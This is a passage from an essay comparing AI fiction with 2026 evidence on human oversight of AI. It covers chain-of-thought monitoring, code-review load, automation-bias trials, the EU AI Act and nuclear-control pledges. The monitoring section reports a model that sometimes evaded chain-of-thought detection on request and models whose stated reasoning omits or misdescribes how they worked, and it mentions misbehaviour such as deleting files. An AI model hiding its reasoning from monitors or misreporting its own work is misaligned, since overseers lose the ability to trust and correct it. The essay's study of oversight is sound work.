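Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the best candidate. In January 2026 he published a long essay called "The Adolescence of Technology" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Its section on economic disruption is titled "Player piano". A commentary, *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, takes this as an apparent reference to Vonnegut's novel, and the section's subject makes that very likely.

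The section title shows that Amodei knew Vonnegut's book and expected some readers to recognise it. It is weaker evidence that the book shaped his thinking. The commentary traces another section title, "The odious apparatus", to Winston Churchill's wartime language, but that doesn't suggest Churchill influenced Amodei's views on AI. Amodei may already have feared for people's jobs and chosen Vonnegut's title because it suited the subject.

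People in the debate also cite Asimov, though not always accurately. *The Evitable Conflict*, a newsletter article by Electe, uses his story as a contrast, arguing that Asimov imagined aligned machines but "We built something else." Its summary mentions a mine that closes in Mexico and a port in East Africa that slows down. Asimov's failing mine is in Spain, the trouble in Mexico is a late canal, and his story has no such port. The mistakes barely affect the article's contrast, but they suggest that people in the debate know the story mostly as a general idea of benevolent machines. Details that might help somebody check such a machine, such as Villafranca's two different answers, tend to get lost.

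Among academic writers, Jedlička cites Samuel Butler as one of those who imagined a backlash against machines, but not Asimov or Vonnegut, whose rebels would have suited his purpose better. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on any of the six works, since a reader can dispute each step without knowing the stories. Alfvén's *Tale* comes closest to that argument, and the KTH historian who wants to republish it is using the present debate to find readers.

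## Whether people can check machine decisions in 2026

The six cases and the gradual disempowerment argument rest on the premise that people who rely on machines find it increasingly hard to check them. Writers in the 1950s and 1960s could only imagine this. In 2025 and 2026, developers, researchers and governments reported on each of the three ways of checking a machine. Their evidence points mostly to a shortage of time and attention, while in the fiction the problem was more often a lack of understanding.

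### Reading a model's reasoning

Engineers design the process that trains a present-day AI model, but nobody writes the rules the model follows. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model's answers improve, much as Samuel's checkers program adjusted its own weights. A clerk who wanted to trace one decision would find only those numbers. Developers can partly make up for this by studying the calculations inside the model as it works, or by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, called the chain of thought.

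It is much easier to check a model's decisions by reading its notes. Before it repairs a piece of software, a model may write several pages in ordinary English, which a person or a second program can search for signs that it is about to break a rule. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues described this check as valuable but "fragile".

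A year later, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, released with the model on 3 September, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers told the model to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The company stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had asked for the behaviour, and it found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in innocent-looking text.

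OpenAI also rates Astra as better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That figure is hard to interpret alongside the other finding, because flags become rarer if a model misbehaves less or if the monitor detects less. The officials in "All the Troubles of the World" had the same difficulty with Multivac's reports about itself. Some misbehaviour, such as deleting somebody's files, leaves traces whatever the model writes, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

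The trend may continue for commercial reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a problem through the same layers of the network several times so that the model can do more work before it writes a word. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead an effort to create an industry-wide standard. Competition between companies, which hardly appears in the stories, could make reasoning unreadable even if every company wanted to be able to read it.

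A model's written reasoning may leave out part of how it reached its answer, even when it looks honest. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions, then looked at the cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about a quarter of those cases.

Anthropic's work on internal states, also from 2025, found a similar gap when one of the company's models added 36 and 59, a sum that Asimov's Myron Aub could have done in his head. The researchers traced the calculation. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

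Here researchers did follow the model's working, and they found that its own account was wrong. Anthropic said that its researchers needed a few hours to understand what they had found for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that their method captured only a fraction of the computation. If fifty words take three hours, and the effort grows only in proportion to length, a 5,000-word report would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

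In Asimov's story, Vincent Silver tells Byerley that no human can check the Machines. That premise is too strong for 2026, when people can check small pieces of a model's working. Wiener's 1960 complaint that understanding comes too late fits better. *Colossus* is a partial match. Within hours, its scientists could no longer follow the computer, and they had no measure of how much they were missing. OpenAI measured the decline in people's ability to check its model and published the result, then released the model the same day with extra monitoring.

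### A company that doubled its output

Most people who use AI at work judge whether its output is good enough without trying to follow how the AI produced it. Software companies are a convenient place to study this because they keep records of who checked what. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague normally reads and approves before the change goes into the product.

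*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted to use AI to double the pull requests completed per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on what staff could spend on AI tools. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after that month with the output of colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

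The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they began to use AI, and kept growing with practice. He and colleagues attribute an increase of roughly one and a half times to AI, and the rest to changes that affected everyone. Reviewing also changed a great deal.

| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
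| Share that the company labelled as AI-written | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

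For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed about 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the later 310, so they were checking more code than before. But the number that no person had looked at rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

Lack of time explains this better than blind trust in the machine. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review than the others. They also received slightly more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to approval. Unlike Silver's staff, the reviewers could read the code, but they had too much of it.

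It is less clear whether the reduced checking did any harm. The share of changes that developers withdrew as faulty did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many repairs in the next two weeks. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects, including code that works today but will be expensive to maintain in three years. The study also covers only one enthusiastic company, which decided what to label as AI-written.

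*Player Piano* is the closest match in the fiction. Vonnegut's managers counted output and rejects and did not measure what their system did to people. The software company's chosen measure likewise recorded the doubling but not the decline in human review. However, the company had records and let outside researchers study them, which Kroner would not have done.

### The same pattern elsewhere

Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period studied, people other than the contributor reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary pull requests. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap vanished after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific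 people caused most of it. Among the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that two-thirds of the pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects came from contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing. Most of these AI-assisted requests closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while the reverse was true of changes people wrote without AI.

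The person in charge may also miss many errors even while paying attention. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human scientist ran three experiments with a team of AI agents led by one of them. The scientist caught 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the subordinate agents' errors. The AI leader was the largest source of errors, but it also caught nearly half of the total, including many of its own. It corrected the scientist too, who once said that no data had come in when the files were already on the disk. A mixed team can catch errors that a person alone would miss, a possibility absent from all six works. But a count of corrections leaves out any error that everybody missed.

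People also decide how carefully to check. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, checked less when the stakes seemed low or time was short. One said that when rushing "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done". Some approved commands without examining them, and others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped thinking about the content. Skimming a low-stakes result is often sensible, since the time saved may outweigh the occasional mistake, but people in a hurry may misjudge the stakes.

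### Whether people notice wrong advice

Researchers can measure how many errors people miss by planting errors in an experiment, but not by studying workplace records, because nobody knows the right answers there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the display design and who is accountable.

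A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. All had completed twenty hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

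Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9 per cent for their reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment the difference was 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. The doctors given flawed advice knew enough to reach the right diagnosis, since the other group did so with the same training. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

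*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven of them rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 45.5 among very experienced ones. Vonnegut's comic scene in which Paul Proteus, the reigning checkers champion, assumes that a checkers machine knows better than he does is therefore more realistic than it looks.

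Pathologists were swayed by AI far less in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. The switch was right 29 times, but the other 38 times, about 7 per cent of all assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these wrong switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

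The tasks differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but it probably matters that the pathologists committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas the radiologists had its suggestion in front of them as they read. People who first reach an answer alone have an independent standard for judging the machine's. Jablonsky had no such standard when he changed Multivac's reports by intuition.

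Warning people that an AI might make mistakes helps a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who had been warned later reported noticing mistakes, against 81.6 per cent of the others. However, noticing errors is easier than correcting them.

A more specific cue did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial with 72 trained doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the opinions of three AI systems from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a range of uncertainty from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The cue probably worked because it showed busy doctors which cases to check. But it came from other AI systems, so its reliability depends on how independent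 they are. Asimov's four Machines each used the others' results as data, so they would all have approved the same mistake.

### The European duty to allow overriding

A person who notices an error also needs the power to act on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, whose main points activeMind.legal reproduces, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, policing and credit decisions. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border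 authorities.

Forbin's sealed mountain would break this rule if the Act did not exempt military systems. The rule would have helped Bud Calhoun, because a manager in Ilium could have hired him regardless of what was on his card. It also covers the shopkeeper's loan, so a bank would need somebody who could grant the loan after the computer refused it.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed it from the original date of 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, now have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and machinery, have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review cautions companies against treating the change as a general pause in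 regulation.

The evidence on reviewers also shows a gap in the rule, which guarantees the ability to override but sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. A clerk responsible for a thousand loan decisions an hour could have a working stop button but too little time to notice when to use it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for putting the duty to enable awareness of automation bias mainly on the companies that supply the systems, although the bias also depends on design and on the setting in which people use them. The analysis also finds the duty hard to enforce. An inspector would probably struggle to prove that a clerk was not aware enough of the bias.

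### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have only promised to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. The United States, Britain and France affirmed this in a joint document in 2022. On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders, meeting in Peru, agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024).

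There has been little progress since then. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusively human control of nuclear command. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* on the Russian website Pravda.Ru. The article also cites a newspaper report of talks on the subject on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in the city on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI, but HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace”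 în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists the four points of the text China published and mentions neither AI nor human control. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the nuclear language "modest".

At a UN conference in early December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

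On paper, the American and Chinese governments have rejected what Jones's President did in *Colossus*, and no government is known to have given a machine the authority to launch. But outsiders can't verify this the way they count missile silos, because software doesn't show up in satellite photographs. The promises also cover only the final decision. In *Fail-Safe* Colonel Grady makes that decision himself, acting on a false order. In 1980 American officers rejected a false warning partly because independent satellites and radars showed nothing. If AI combines those sources into a single assessment before an officer sees them, the officer still makes the decision but can no longer compare the sources.

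War on the Rocks' article therefore argues that a human in the loop is not enough. It proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power stations, and test every combination of AI and older equipment against it. This would at least direct attention to the whole system, but the actual probability would be very hard to estimate. Nuclear forces have been on alert for some seventy years without an accidental launch, which rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 4 per cent. Any lower estimate has to come from a model of how the system might fail, and a model can omit something important, as the one behind the 99.9 per cent warning in 1960 omitted the moon.
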